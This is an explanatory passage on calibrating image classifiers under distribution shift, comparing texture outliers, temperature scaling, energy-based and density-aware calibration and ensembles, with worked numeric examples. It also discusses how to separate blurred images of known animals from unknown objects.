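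If a change of camera reduces accuracy to 75%, the network is now overconfident by 0.07 instead of 0.10. On the original in-domain images, however, it is underconfident by 0.03. Its confidence is also too high for the mixture of images and textures, because only 85 of the 110 answers (77%) are right, while the uniform label counts each answer to a texture as half right.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods using the textures gave the best calibration on shifted images across all eight datasets, by both ECE and Brier score. On five of the eight, however, better calibration on shifted images tended to come with worse calibration on in-domain images, especially by ECE. The results were similar for networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad data. For these fine-tuned networks, temperature scaling with textures had the best average of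 in-domain and shifted calibration on six of the eight datasets.

The textures may help mainly by making the network less confident in general. One piece of evidence is that networks trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on confident outputs, but without outliers or later correction, did about as well on shifted images as the methods that used textures. The study found no significant difference between the two groups.

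### Energy-based and density-aware calibration

A single temperature treats all images alike. The study also tested two methods that give each image its own temperature. Energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon developed in 2024, uses the energy of the logits, −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is high when all the logits are low. It works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature T₀ on the in-domain calibration images, and compute the energy of these images and of the outliers.
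2. Fit one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified images, and another to the energies of misclassified images and outliers together.
3. For a new image, let P₁ and P₂ be the heights of the two curves at its energy. Its temperature is T₀ − θ₁ · P₁ + θ₂ · P₂, with θ₁ and θ₂ chosen to minimise the squared error of the probabilities.

Suppose T₀ = 1.5 and both weights are 1. An image with heights of 0.3 and 0.1 gets a temperature of 1.3. An image with heights of 0.05 and 0.4, whose energy is more typical of errors and outliers, gets a temperature of 1.85.

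This method labels each outlier with a zero for every class, which is the correct probability. But softmax outputs must sum to 1, so their squared error against all zeros is smallest when each of the K classes gets 1/K. The all-zero label therefore has much the same effect as a uniform one.

Kim and Kwon reported that their energy-based method gave better results than many other methods on artificially corrupted images. Those other methods had not used outliers, so Roschewitz and colleagues gave the simpler methods the same textures that the energy-based method had used, and also tested the energy-based method without them. Once they accounted for the textures, they found no significant differences between the calibration methods. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as the energy-based method and gave the most consistent results.

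Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature using the distance from an image to its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space, measured at several layers. It needs no outliers, and a developer can combine it with other methods. In the study it helped considerably on mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on many of the other datasets.

The advice is reversed for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, in ensembles of three networks, textures often worsened calibration on shifted images, and even more on in-domain ones. They recommend fitting an ordinary temperature to each network, without outliers, and then averaging. A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence when the networks disagree. If three networks give cow probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is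 0.7, and softening each one first could make the ensemble underconfident.

This study does not show that any of these methods produces calibrated rejection, because the networks have no "unknown" output and all the test images belong to known classes. The textures appear only in the calibration set.

### Unusual animals and unknown objects

A classifier should be less confident in "cow" when shown a blurred image of a cow or a picture of a screwdriver, but it should reject only the screwdriver as unknown. Methods that learn from outliers can easily fail to make this distinction. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using validation outliers that they made partly by corrupting in-domain images, for example with speckle noise or inverted colours. An image of a cow with speckle noise still shows a cow, so a λ chosen this way may make the network less likely to name species that it could have recognised.

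Kong and colleagues' method for training text classifiers carries a similar risk. Instead of using a collection of outliers, it shifts the numerical representation of a training article by a fairly large amount, in a direction that increases the loss, and penalises confident outputs on the result. The shifted version is meant to lie outside the range of normal text, but the method does not check whether it still belongs to the article's original topic.

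Familiar but ambiguous inputs can also get nearly uniform softmax probabilities, which makes them hard to tell from outliers. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* tries to separate the two by using the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Its training loss encourages logits of about 5 for in-domain images and about −5 for outliers. Logits of (5, 5, 5) and (−5, −5, −5) both give each of three classes a probability of 0.33, but the first set indicates a familiar image that is hard to classify and the second an unfamiliar one. The level of the logits is only a novelty score, and turning it into a probability of "unknown" would take a further step, such as the extra logit in unified uncertainty calibration.

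A calibrated classifier can still reject unusual animals as unknown objects. Suppose 100 blurred animals and 100 other objects produce the same logits and the same novelty score, and the network predicts the right species for 60 of the animals. The calibrated output for all 200 is 0.3 for the predicted species, 0.2 for the other species combined and 0.5 for "unknown". If the classifier reports the most probable label, it rejects all 200 and loses the 60 correct answers. To keep them, it needs features that separate blurred animals from other objects.

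A developer could try to teach the network such features by training it on blurred images of animals labelled by species, and on images of other objects labelled "unknown". The shifts in the training images would have to resemble those the network encounters in use. Roschewitz and colleagues make the same point about an older method that randomly alters the calibration images, which helps only to the extent that the alterations capture the shifts that occur later.

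A test of this approach would need familiar images, shifted images of known classes and images of unknown objects, in stated proportions. The calibration test for Outlier Exposure had no separate set of shifted images from known classes, so a classifier could do well on it even if it rejected every blurred image of a known animal. The 2025 study had no unknown objects, so a classifier could do well there even if it assigned every unknown object to a known class.
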